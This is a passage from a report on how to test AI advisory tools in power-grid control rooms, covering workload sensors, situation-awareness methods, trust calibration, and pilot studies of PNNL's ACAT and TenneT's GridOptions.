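|---|---|---|
| Intervals (ms) | 800, 840, 790, 830, 810 | 700, 710, 695, 705, 700 |
| Successive differences (ms) | +40, −50, +40, −20 | +10, −15, +10, −5 |
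| Average squared difference | 1,525 | 112.5 |
| RMSSD | about 39 ms | about 11 ms |
| SDNN | about 21 ms | about 6 ms |

SDNN does not depend on the order of the intervals. If the five quiet intervals came in rising order, from 790 to 840 ms, SDNN would still be 21 ms, but RMSSD would drop to 13 ms. RMSSD therefore mainly reflects changes from one beat to the next, while SDNN also includes slow drifts, such as an operator's heart rate slowing after a difficult call.

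Both measures are very sensitive to recording errors. If the sensor misses the peak between the second and third quiet intervals (840 and 790 ms), it merges them into one interval of 1,630 ms, and RMSSD jumps from 39 to 666 ms. Testers have to find and remove such errors before they calculate anything.

Five beats take about four seconds, which is enough to show the arithmetic but far too short for a measurement. Under guidelines published by European and North American cardiology societies in 1996, short-term recordings should last five minutes and long-term ones 24 hours, and SDNN shouldn't be compared between recordings of different lengths. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have calculated RMSSD from as little as ten seconds, while SDNN needs one to two minutes. A five-minute recording covers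 most of a six-minute decision window, so it can't separate the minute in which the operator read the AI tool's advice from the minute in which they checked it. Shorter recordings could, but a single sigh or movement would affect the result much more.

Phone calls complicate heart measurements because speaking changes how people breathe, and the heart speeds up slightly when they breathe in and slows when they breathe out. An operator's heart rate variability may change during a call even if the call is easy. Testers can record each operator reading out a routine message and compare phone calls with that recording. They should also log when operators stand up or reach across the desk, because posture affects the heart and movement disturbs the electrodes.

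### The disputed frequency ratio

Software can also split the variation in heartbeat intervals into slow and fast waves. The ratio of the two is

LF/HF = power between 0.04 and 0.15 Hz / power between 0.15 and 0.4 Hz

Many researchers have treated a high ratio of slow to fast waves in heart rate as a sign of stress. They assume that the slow waves come from the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for effort, and the fast waves from the parasympathetic nerves, which calm it. Critics reply that the parasympathetic nerves also produce much of the slow variation, and that activity in one system doesn't always fall as the other rises, because both can become more active at once.

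Breathing alone can also change the ratio. An operator who takes 12 breaths a minute produces waves in heart rate at 0.2 Hz, in the fast band. If the operator slows to eight breaths a minute while talking, the waves move to 0.13 Hz, in the slow band, and the ratio rises even without stress. Operators talk on the phone so often that testers should leave the ratio out.

### Heart recordings from grid operators

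Afzal and colleagues recorded three operators during training exercises and live shifts at the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the interconnected grid of eastern and south-eastern Australia. After each session, the operators rated eight kinds of mental demand from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

The heart signal and the ratings often disagreed. In a simulated bushfire, an operator with 15 years' experience rated the workload at 31 before the first reports of fire and 80 afterwards, but the heart signal moved in the direction the researchers interpret as less stress. A colleague with less than a year's experience later rated the workload at only 10, apparently while watching the others, but had a heart signal that suggested more stress. The researchers think the tense atmosphere may have affected the newcomer. The newcomer's rating and heart signal could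 both be right, because someone can be tense with little to do.

The paper reports RMSSD values between 0.59 and 0.89 but gives no unit. If they are in seconds, they are more than ten times the usual RMSSD of an adult at rest. They would fit the average interval between heartbeats at a pulse of 67 to 102 beats a minute, so the study may have tracked heart rate instead of heart rate variability.

Whatever the values represent, each session needs its own baseline, because they can differ far more between sessions than within one. Within a session they never changed by more than 0.04. On one live shift, the newcomer's value was 0.65 during the morning handover and 0.89 in the afternoon, although the workload ratings were similar, at 90 and 80. If testers had recorded work without an AI tool in the morning and with it in the afternoon, they could have mistaken this difference for an effect of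 the tool.

To bother the operators less, the researchers put the electrodes on their wrists instead of their chests. The electrodes rubbed against the desk, and one operator's recording from a whole training session was unusable.

### Pupils, gaze and blinks

Eye-tracking glasses film the wearer's eyes and the scene ahead. Software uses the video to calculate where the wearer is looking and how wide their pupils are.

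Mental effort widens the pupils, usually by less than half a millimetre, while light can change them by several millimetres. An operator who turns from a dark grid diagram to a white study program may have smaller pupils even though the work has become harder. Testers can correct for this by first asking the operator to look at each display without a task:

relative pupil size = size during the task / size while looking at the same display at rest

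Suppose an operator's pupils measure 4.2 mm during work on the dark diagram and 4.0 mm at rest, a ratio of 1.05. On the white display they measure 3.3 mm and 3.0 mm, a ratio of 1.10. The pupils are smaller on the white display, but the increase due to the task is larger. Dividing by the resting size works for one or two displays but becomes unreliable when the operator glances between seven screens, because pupils take a moment to adjust to each one.

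Between jumps, the eyes rest on one spot, which is called a fixation. Testers can measure how long fixations last, how widely they are spread and how often the gaze moves from one screen to another. None of these measures has a fixed relationship with workload. A long fixation, for example, can mean concentration, interest or confusion. Afzal and colleagues describe an earlier process control experiment in which people who handled a disturbance successfully moved their gaze around less while carrying out the remedy than those who did not. During normal operation, the two groups looked around to a similar extent. Testers should therefore only compare gaze measurements taken at the same stage of a task.

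Gaze is more useful for finding out what makes the work hard. In the bushfire exercise, the experienced operator spent about 40% of one phase looking at the screen with the written procedure, repeatedly switching to other screens to carry out its steps. The procedures were text documents that operators had to find among hundreds of others. A workload score would have shown that the operator was busy, but the gaze record also suggests linking the procedure to the displays it refers to.

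In a test with seeded errors, eye tracking can also show whether an operator looked at the old time stamp beside the AI tool's advice, which a click log doesn't record. It can't show whether the operator understood what the time stamp meant. Kovesdi, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Human Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, link eye movements to both situation awareness and workload, so a change in gaze alone doesn't show which has changed.

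People blink less when they watch something closely, but more when they are tired or talking. An operator who is both busy and tired may therefore blink at a normal rate. An ordinary camera can count blinks, so the operator doesn't have to wear anything.

Eye-tracking glasses cause more trouble. They need calibration, can slip and may not work well over an operator's own spectacles. In the Australian study, only one operator could wear them in each session, and when they disconnected during an exercise, the researchers could not stop the exercise to restart them. Some models also take only 50 measurements a second, so they record just two during a 40-millisecond jump of the eyes, too few to estimate its speed reliably.

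### EEG and near-infrared spectroscopy

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltages produced by large groups of nerve cells. During harder mental work, theta waves (four to eight a second) usually become stronger at the front of the head, and alpha waves (eight to 13 a second) become weaker towards the back. A simple index combines the two:

EEG workload index = theta power at the front / alpha power at the back

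If theta power rises from 12 to 15 units and alpha power falls from 10 to 6, the index rises from 1.2 to 2.5. EEG reacts within a fraction of a second, so it could in principle separate reading the advice from checking it. But the signals are only millionths of a volt, and talking, chewing or moving the eyes can mask them. Afzal and colleagues decided against EEG because it is more intrusive than an ECG and more easily disturbed by movement.

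Results from the nuclear industry are mixed. *Investigating Workload Measures In The Nuclear Domain* (2014) reports an experiment in which EEG, ECG and the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not show the expected differences between common control room tasks.

Later analyses of four nuclear simulator studies were more favourable, with most workload measures responding clearly to changes in the task. Grid testers should first check that a sensor can distinguish a routine scenario from a very busy one. If it can't, it will not detect the smaller effect of an AI tool.

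Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the forehead and measures how much returns. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood that has given it up, so the sensor can calculate

oxygen saturation = haemoglobin with oxygen / all haemoglobin

A busier part of the brain receives more oxygenated blood. If oxygen saturation there rises from 70% at rest to 71.4% during a task, it has increased by 2% of its resting value. This measure is slower than EEG because the blood supply takes several seconds to respond, but movement disrupts it less.

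Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, studied 38 controllers of local electricity networks in Australia. The controllers wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor above the right eyebrow that measured oxygen saturation during two 20-minute periods of normal work. They had first completed online tasks that tested how well they used cues, for example by finding the area of concern in a substation diagram. Those who used cues well showed smaller rises in oxygen saturation, even after the researchers allowed for how busy each person felt. The eye measures did not differ significantly between the groups.

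The study shows that grid staff can wear such a sensor at work. It is weaker evidence that the sensor measures workload, because it compared people with different skill levels and did not vary task difficulty. The researchers used the oxygen readings themselves to infer that skilled controllers had a lower workload.

### A process-plant simulator with four set-ups

The largest of these experiments with AI advice comes from process control. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers divided them equally into four groups:

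| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three faults, the last of which brought a flood of alarms. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that measured pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

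The paper reports only the participants' ratings of the support they received. For the first fault, group 1 rated the help in telling urgent alarms from others at an average of 2.81 out of 5, compared with 4.27 to 4.43 in the other groups. This was expected because group 1 had no such help. Ratings of the procedures differed little. The clearest difference was for the second fault, when group 2 rated its paper procedures at 4.57 and the AI group rated its procedures at 3.98.

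The observations in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) are more informative. Group 1 reacted more slowly and opened more displays than necessary. Many people in the AI group preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was running out. Others tried to follow both, thought the two contradicted each other and stopped using the AI. Grid testers should watch for this extra work of reconciling two sources, which a simple comparison of workload with and without a tool could miss.

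Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, then analysed the sensor data from 47 participants who had screen-based procedures, with or without AI advice. Those with AI advice recovered from faults faster and rated their workload lower, but they scored lower on situation awareness, and the consequences of the faults were nearly the same in both groups.

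The sensor results were mixed. The AI group had a lower pulse and smaller pupils, which suggests less strain, but higher skin conductance and skin temperature, which the researchers associate with greater arousal. Measuring only pulse would therefore have led to a different conclusion than measuring only skin conductance. The difference in pupil size may have come partly from the display, because the AI group spent more time looking at the box with the AI's suggestions.

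### Does combining signals help?

Combining sensors helps most when they make different errors. For two signals that are equally good at telling high workload from normal workload,

combined *d′* = *d′* × √(2 / (1 + *ρ*))

where *d′* is the sensitivity of each signal and *ρ* is the correlation between their random errors. If each has a *d′* of 1 and their errors are unrelated, the combination reaches 1.41. If the correlation is 0.8, it reaches only 1.05. Pulse and skin conductance both react when someone is startled, so adding one to the other may gain little. Pulse and gaze are probably a better pair.

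Physiological signals can also match questionnaire results. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), eight pairs of students steered two simulated robots through a nuclear plant. With a shared display, average scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were 38.2 when partners sat together and 57.7 when they worked apart. Blinks, skin conductance and facial temperature were consistent with this difference. This makes the result more credible, but the questionnaire alone would have led to the same conclusion.

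A company may not need body sensors. Abbas and colleagues predicted which participants would fail during the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy, using only records of the plant, the alarms and the participants' actions. They used a hidden Markov model, which represents a person and a plant as moving through a few unobservable states and infers the current state from the sequence of recorded events. One of the model's three states appeared only in participants who failed, often well before the failure. The model predicts failure, not workload, but preventing failure is a control room's main goal, and grid companies already keep similar logs.

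### Do the models work for new people?

Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, report that eye-tracking data from licensed controllers in a realistic simulator predicted workload with high performance. They sorted workload into categories based on the Cooper–Harper rating scale. A model trained on ratings can at best reproduce them, including their weaknesses.

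How researchers split their data into training and test sets matters as much as the accuracy they report. If they assign individual seconds of recording at random, both sets will contain almost identical seconds from the same person. The model may then learn that one operator has small pupils and was usually busy, which doesn't help it measure anyone else's workload. A fair test uses people whose data was left out of training. With eight operators, testers train the model on seven, test it on the eighth and repeat until each has been left out once. They should publish all eight results as well as the average.

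A short personal baseline often makes transfer easier because the model then uses changes from that baseline instead of absolute values. The baseline should come from the same day.

Even a model that transfers well can give mostly false warnings. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of overloaded minutes and 90% of normal ones, and an operator is overloaded for 20 of every 1,000 minutes. It will flag 18 overloaded minutes and 98 normal ones, so only 16% of its warnings will be right. That may be good enough for choosing which parts of a recording to review after a test, but not for deciding during a shift that an operator can no longer cope.

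### Privacy and consent

An ECG can reveal an irregular heartbeat as well as workload, so testers have to decide beforehand who will tell the operator about a possible medical problem. Eye-tracking glasses also film screens with confidential grid information and colleagues who may not have agreed to take part.

Operators may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. European data protection authorities therefore doubt that employees' consent is usually freely given. European law also gives health data special protection. It helps if someone outside the company recruits the participants and managers never see individual results. Afzal and colleagues asked for consent again before every session. Kenan and colleagues let participants withdraw at any time and have their data deleted up to seven days after the study.

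Removing names does little to protect operators' anonymity in a small control room. The Australian paper refers to its three operators only by number, but gives their experience as less than one year, 15 years and nearly 30 years, so their colleagues could probably recognise them. A company with eight operators should publish group results and leave individual recordings with an outside research team, which deletes them on an agreed date.

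Permanent monitoring raises harder questions than a test lasting a few days. Abbas and colleagues propose using predictions of human failure to support supervisors or to offer a handover to automation. Operators who know that a warning may reach their supervisor have a reason to look calm and avoid asking for help, which would make both the control room's work and the data worse. At the false-warning rate in the example above, most warnings on their record would also be false.

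The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Physical states such as fatigue are not emotions under the Act, but a system that reports stress is harder to classify. Companies should get legal advice before they buy one, and agree with staff in writing that nobody will use the recordings to assess performance, plan shifts or decide on promotion.

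## Measuring situation awareness and trust

An operator can have a calm pulse, report a low workload and still be unable to take over from an AI tool. If the tool has handled congestion for two hours, the operator may not know that line 3 is out of service, that a neighbouring company has just opened line 6 or how fast demand is rising. They may need most of a six-minute decision window to find out, and until then they can't judge the tool's advice because they have nothing to compare it with.

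This operator lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Workload measures can't replace a test of situation awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but in 30% of participants it did not correlate with either workload measure. In the process-plant experiment by Abbas and colleagues, people with AI advice reported lower workload and also scored lower on situation awareness.

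### Awareness in power control rooms

Panteli and Kirschen note in *Situation awareness in power systems* that inadequate awareness contributed to several large grid disturbances. Most researchers use the three-level definition of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley. After the 2003 blackout, she and others studied the awareness of transmission operators. Their work produced a baseline measurement of operators' awareness, design principles for grid displays and a goal-directed task analysis of the operators' job, according to Gooris, Peres and colleagues (2022) in *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness*.

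In a goal-directed task analysis, researchers ask operators what their goals are, which decisions each goal requires and what they need to know for each decision. If the goal is to keep line 2 within its limit, one decision is whether to order redispatch. To decide, the operator needs to know the present flow, whether the region could survive another failure and how the flow will change. Testers can turn each need into a test question.

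PNNL (2007) found that besides using their screens, operators phone each other to improve or check their picture of the grid. They mostly ask for predictable information that their displays could show, but they would still need to call to learn what other people are doing. A test should therefore include questions about people, such as whether a crew is at work on line 5.

### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

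Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know at a particular moment. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, give detailed rules for it. On the grid, a test would go as follows:

1. Operators practise the method in three to five training trials.
2. At a random moment after the first three minutes of a scenario, the simulation stops and all screens go blank.
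3. The operator answers 10 to 15 questions about present values, their meaning and what comes next. This should take no more than two minutes, which leaves about 8 to 12 seconds per question.
4. The screens come back and the scenario continues from the same point.
5. The simulation stops again three to six minutes later, so that each scenario has at least two or three stops.
6. Testers compare the answers with the true state of the grid at each stop.

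*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that questions must be relevant and clear, and that testers must be able to decide easily whether an answer is right. Here are three for the congested region around line 2:

| Level | Question | Right answer in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | Which lines in the region are out of service? | Lines 3 and 6 |
| Meaning | Can the region withstand the loss of any one line at the moment? | No. Losing line 1 would overload line 2. |
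| What comes next | If demand keeps rising at the present rate and nothing else fails, when will line 2 reach its limit? | In about 15 minutes, because it is at 70% and gaining two percentage points a minute |

Testers should score each level separately. Suppose all eight operators answer the first question correctly, seven answer the second and two answer the third. The combined score of 17 out of 24, or 71%, hides that six operators don't know how soon they will have to act.

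The rules also require longer scenarios than the ten-minute trials at PNNL. In ten minutes, three stops could come no earlier than minutes 3, 6 and 9, so operators would soon learn when to expect them. In a scenario of 20 to 30 minutes, the stops can come at random times.

Critics object that SAGAT's questions can change what people notice. An operator who has just listed the lines out of service will probably remember that line 6 is out when the tool recommends opening line 5. Testers should therefore use SAGAT and seeded errors in separate trials.

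### Questions during work and self-ratings

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a tester phones the operator and asks one question without pausing the scenario or hiding any displays. Because operators can look up the answer, the main measure is how long they take to give it. This suits control rooms, where operators need to know where to find each flow but don't need to remember them all. Operators can also delay picking up the phone until they are less busy, so testers should time the pickup separately from the answer.

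The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own awareness after the scenario. In its short form, they rate three things from 1 to 7, and testers calculate

SART score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

An operator who rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5 scores 8 on SART. If demand rises to 6 and the operator understands the grid just as well, the score falls to 5. SART therefore partly measures workload. It also depends on operators knowing what they have missed, so someone who never noticed that line 6 was out of service can honestly report excellent understanding.

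### How far the measures agree

According to Moens and colleagues, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the two question methods. SART ratings are related to workload and to people's confidence in their own awareness, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after a good result.

SAGAT has the most supporting evidence. Across 152 studies, it detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between two displays, 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure, the rate was 94%. SPAM's rate was 64%. SPAM also worsened performance or workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. All these figures come from reviews by Endsley, who developed SAGAT, although the studies had many different authors.

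Endsley also concluded that awareness predicts performance well, but this is less secure. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, reanalysed 38 of the papers behind that conclusion. Endsley had averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations, which gave 0.46. The average of all 241 reported correlations was 0.29. Squaring these figures shows that awareness accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a moderate association.

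Testers of AI tools most need to know whether people with good awareness catch more errors. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) examined this with 12 air traffic control instructors. They planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, in two 30-minute scenarios and measured awareness with SAGAT, SPAM and SART in three others. The instructors caught 50% of the errors alone and 54% with a colleague. None of the awareness measures predicted how many errors an instructor caught alone. With a colleague, instructors who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the present caught more errors, but this explained only 20% of the variation.

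A study of twelve people, with four scored errors in each scenario, is too small to rule out a link between awareness scores and overriding wrong advice. But a grid company can't assume that operators with high scores will override wrong advice, so it still has to test them with seeded errors. An awareness test can then help explain why operators missed an error.

The instructors' results also show why the three levels need separate scores. Instructors who correctly answered more questions about the future had fewer control actions left to do at the end, while those who correctly answered more questions about the present had more left. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may concentrate on the present at the expense of the future.

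Eye tracking can add detail about the first level, perception. Gooris and colleagues tested three people familiar with a simulated 42-node grid, in a scenario where a tornado disconnected three lines. When adjusting a generator, the participants spent about 17 seconds looking at the field for its new output but less than four looking at its output limits. They often asked for more power than the generator could produce, and so got no additional power. An operator who makes this mistake during redispatch has chosen a sound remedy but won't clear the overload.

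### What operators say about trust

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is what an operator does with the tool's advice. An operator may follow a tool they distrust because only one minute is left, or reject advice from one they trust in favour of a familiar remedy. The reliance ratios from override tests measure only behaviour, so testers need another method to measure trust.

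Wenskovitch and colleagues used a questionnaire that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. People rate how much they agree with statements about five aspects of trust, and this study used a scale from 1 to 5. The example statements below are adapted to a grid tool.

| Aspect | Example statement | Why a high rating can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The tool gives the same advice in the same situation. | It may be wrong in the same way every time. |
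| Technical competence | The tool's advice is as good as an expert's. | The operator may have seen only routine cases. |
| Understandability | I can predict what the tool will do. | The operator may never have checked such a prediction. |
| Faith | The tool will cope with situations it has never met. | Nobody has evidence for this yet. |
| Personal attachment | I would rather work with the tool than without it. | The tool may be pleasant to use because it saves checking. |

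The first three aspects concern what people think about a tool, and the last two concern how they feel about it. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust* describes the two emotional aspects as the strongest indicators of trust. But a grid company should treat a high faith score as a warning, because AI tools are most likely to fail in situations nobody has tested. Testers should therefore report the five scores separately instead of adding them up.

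Wenskovitch and colleagues also adapted the statements to the written operating procedures and used that version after trials without the tool, so operators' ratings of the tool can be compared with their ratings of the procedures. A 3.5 for the tool means something different if the same operator gives the procedures a 4.5 rather than a 2.5.

Another weakness of the questionnaire, which Aalto University notes, is that researchers have tested it but not reported a full validation. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) describes such a validation for a scale measuring non-experts' trust in medical AI. The six stages of developing that scale included checking whether the statements formed the intended groups, whether the results were consistent and whether the scale measured trust at all. A grid company can't simply adopt the scale, because its operators are experts and work under different conditions.

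### Comparing trust with the tool's accuracy

Trust ratings don't show whether the trust is justified. To find out, testers can ask, "Out of 100 recommendations in this kind of situation, how many would be right?" They then calculate

calibration gap = operator's estimate − true accuracy

The operator trusts the tool too much if the gap is positive and too little if it is negative. In this invented example, 80% of recommendations concern routine congestion, 15% planned outages and 5% storms.

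| Situation | True accuracy | Operator's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine congestion | 97% | 90% | −7 points |
| Planned outage nearby | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Storm with several lines out | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| All recommendations | 94% | 90% | −4 points |

Overall, this operator seems slightly too sceptical, but in storms they trust the tool far too much.

Trusting the advice too little or too much can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that following wrong advice does 20 units of harm and that a check always finds the error. On a quiet day, the effort of a check is equivalent to one unit of harm, so checking is worthwhile if more than 5% of the advice is wrong. The operator believes that 10% is wrong and checks, although the true figure is 3%. In a storm, time is short and a check is equivalent to four units of harm, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 20% of the advice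 is wrong. The operator believes that 15% is wrong and accepts the advice unchecked, although the true figure is 40%.

Testers have to measure the tool's true accuracy on a separate set of cases that engineers have checked, because the error rate in the trials with operators has been deliberately raised. They should also ask for operators' estimates of its accuracy before those trials, because operators who have just seen one wrong recommendation in six may lower their estimates. The true accuracy is also uncertain for rare situations. If the tool was right in 12 of 20 storm cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

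### Is high trust a good target?

Companies have a reason to want high trust, because operators who distrust a good tool will ignore it. But in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Setting a target for trust ratings also encourages developers to make explanations persuasive instead of easy to check.

A better target is a small calibration gap in every kind of situation. In the example, that means high trust for routine congestion and much lower trust for storms. If operators are right to distrust the tool in storms, the company should improve it or switch it off in those conditions rather than try to persuade operators to trust it.

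People can adjust their trust in a system quickly if they see its results. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use three systems that predicted whether they would like a song. The systems were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, but participants didn't know this. After ten songs, their trust ratings already reflected the differences in accuracy. However, participants learned within seconds whether each prediction was right, while a grid operator who rejects a switching action may never learn whether it would have worked. A company can provide this feedback by simulating rejected recommendations afterwards and showing operators the results for each kind of situation.

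### Inferring trust from behaviour and body signals

Cheung and colleagues argue for measuring trust without questions, because questions interrupt people, can't be asked continuously and may produce biased answers. They recorded participants' brain waves and pupil size. Theta waves, one of the brain rhythms also used to measure workload, were weaker with the 80% system than with the other two. Their strength did not differ significantly between the 50% and 20% systems, although participants clearly trusted the 50% system more, so theta readings could not have been used to tell which of these two systems someone trusted. Pupil size differed between systems only for certain combinations of prediction and song.

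Both signals also change with workload. During a storm, control room operators' workload would rise and their trust might fall, so testers could not tell which had changed the signals. The experiment also concerned musical taste, where a wrong prediction does no harm.

Other researchers infer trust from how much attention people give to monitoring an automated system. Grid testers could do the same by counting from their logs how often operators check advice before accepting it. But an operator may skip a check because they trust the tool, have no time or had already planned the same action. Comparing the log with the operator's estimate of the tool's accuracy can help separate these causes. If an operator estimates that the tool is right only 60% of the time in storms but accepts its storm advice unchecked, too much trust is probably not the reason, and testers should find out whether the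 operator had time to check.

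## What studies with grid operators have found

Much of the evidence on override, explanations and trust comes from students, programmers and air traffic controllers. Two published studies gave an AI tool to people who know grid operation and measured the results: a 2022 pilot at PNNL (the US laboratory with the replica control room) and a 2025 evaluation at the Dutch transmission company TenneT. Other researchers have watched operators at work, asked for their opinions or planned larger tests. None of this research shows how often a company's operators would catch a wrong recommendation, but it does show a good deal about why people ignore a tool and what a better test should include.

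### PNNL's contingency recommender

Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), an early prototype that suggested remedies when contingency analysis found a problem. Its developers simulated a grid under many combinations of demand and generation and trained a neural network on the resulting violations. For each new problem, an algorithm compared the current grid with known stable states and worked out a sequence of actions to reach one of them. The neural network checked whether these actions would cause new violations, and the tool displayed the sequence as text on a large monitor.

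The only participant, a research engineer with control room experience, spent parts of three days in the laboratory, starting with training. The engineer alone played the transmission operator, the reliability coordinator and the balancing authority (the organisation that matches supply and demand). The full paper covers seven scenarios. A shorter paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), covers six.

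The table compares the first attempt without the tool to the attempt with it. The intervention score rises with each switching action and with the size of changes in generation. The violation score adds up how far equipment on the simulated live grid was still outside its limits at the end. Lower is better for both.

| Scenario | Minutes, without / with | Intervention, without / with | Violations left, without / with |
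|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 9.9 / solved from memory | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 7.7 / 1.7 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Overloads between two regions (easy) | 7.0 / 10.5 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Loss of a transformer in the south (medium) | 7.8 / 15.3 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 10.1 / 12.0 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
| Voltage collapse in the west (medium) | 4.8 / 2.5 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
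| Possible blackout (hard) | 9.3 / 12.4 | 565 / 876 | 1 / 0 |

In the six scenarios with two usable times, the participant took 7.8 minutes on average without the tool and 9.1 minutes with it. The difference is far from statistically significant, and it is distorted because the participant got faster with practice. The tool did not clearly improve the solutions either. The participant intervened more heavily with the tool in four scenarios and less heavily in three, one of them by a negligible amount.

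The voltage collapse in the west is the most instructive case. The participant solved it in half the time with the tool, and the attempt with the tool came first, so familiarity with the scenario can't explain the gain. In the study program, the participant found a solution that removed every violation. On the live grid, they skipped one step, switching a reactor, because they were confident that the grid would be fine without it. As a result, more violations remained than in the attempt without the tool. A test that measured only the time until the participant gave the order, without checking the final state of the grid, would have counted this trial as a success for the tool.

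In the hardest scenario, the contingency analysis program failed to find a solution, which left the participant with only the written procedures and the tool. The participant removed all violations with the tool and nearly all without it, but intervened about 55% more heavily with it. There was no operations engineer to phone, so the pilot could not test escalation in the scenario where it was most needed.

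### Workload and trust in the pilot

The participant's heart rate variability, measured as SDNN, started each trial at about 35 to 50 milliseconds and dropped between the third and fifth minutes, which suggests a higher workload. With the tool, it dropped slightly earlier. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that the participant distrusted the advice and put effort into checking it. This is plausible, but the data come from only one person. Variability also stayed low after the fifth minute, but operators would be giving others instructions by then, and speech alone can change heart rate variability.

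The workload ratings hardly differed with and without the tool. Average ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were all between 1.3 and 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. When the transformer failed, the heart signal suggested a higher workload without the tool, while the ratings suggested a higher workload with it. The participant gave their own performance the best possible rating in every scenario, including the two in which clear violations remained on the live grid.

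Trust in the tool was low, with average ratings of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. After the first trial, the participant considered the tool about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures. That opinion worsened by the second trial and then barely changed, even when the tool helped. Among the statements about understanding the tool, "I understand how ACAT will assist me with decisions I have to make" had the lowest average, 1.86. The participant had a fair idea of how the tool behaved but did not see how it could help.

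The participant explained why in the interview. The tool named places by bus number, the label of a connection point in the computer model, while operators know substations by name. The participant had to translate each recommendation before using it, and said that interpreting the advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it. The tool also recommended load shedding too often and raising generation too rarely. The participant did not need to shed load in any scenario. The tool never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants, both common remedies.

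This is weak evidence of successful override, because the pilot did not measure override and nobody had classified each recommendation as right or wrong beforehand. Load shedding is also an unusually easy error to spot, because every operator knows it is the last resort. The participant often disregarded the tool altogether, so they may have rejected bad advice without recognising it as bad.

The pilot was still worth running because, in three part-days with one knowledgeable user, it revealed the problem with the bus numbers, which developers could fix before taking up any operator's time. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making such a tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust unless its advice also improves.

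### Did the larger study follow?

The researchers planned a larger study with several engineers, but a later paper from the same laboratory does not establish that it took place. Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, report that participants reduced the violation score in 85% of scenarios. In 57% of scenarios, a person with the tool changed generation and other continuous settings no more than the person alone did, and in 83% they changed these settings less than the tool's own solution did.

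These percentages are close to six out of seven, four out of seven and five out of six, and the pilot had seven scenarios, so the paper may be a new analysis of the same trials. If so, it adds a useful comparison but no new participants. With the tool available, the participant usually found a solution with smaller changes than the tool's own. However, the participant matched or beat their own unaided result in only slightly more than half of the scenarios.

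### How GridOptions proposes remedies

TenneT's GridOptions is much closer to operators' daily work than ACAT was. It helps senior operators prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. Forecasting software calculates the expected flows, and GridOptions searches for ways to relieve overloads by changing how substations connect the lines. Its search method, quality-diversity optimisation, keeps a varied set of good plans instead of a single best one. The tool evaluates plans on several goals, because a plan that removes the most congestion may also require the most switching. Operators see the evidence on each plan and make the choice themselves.

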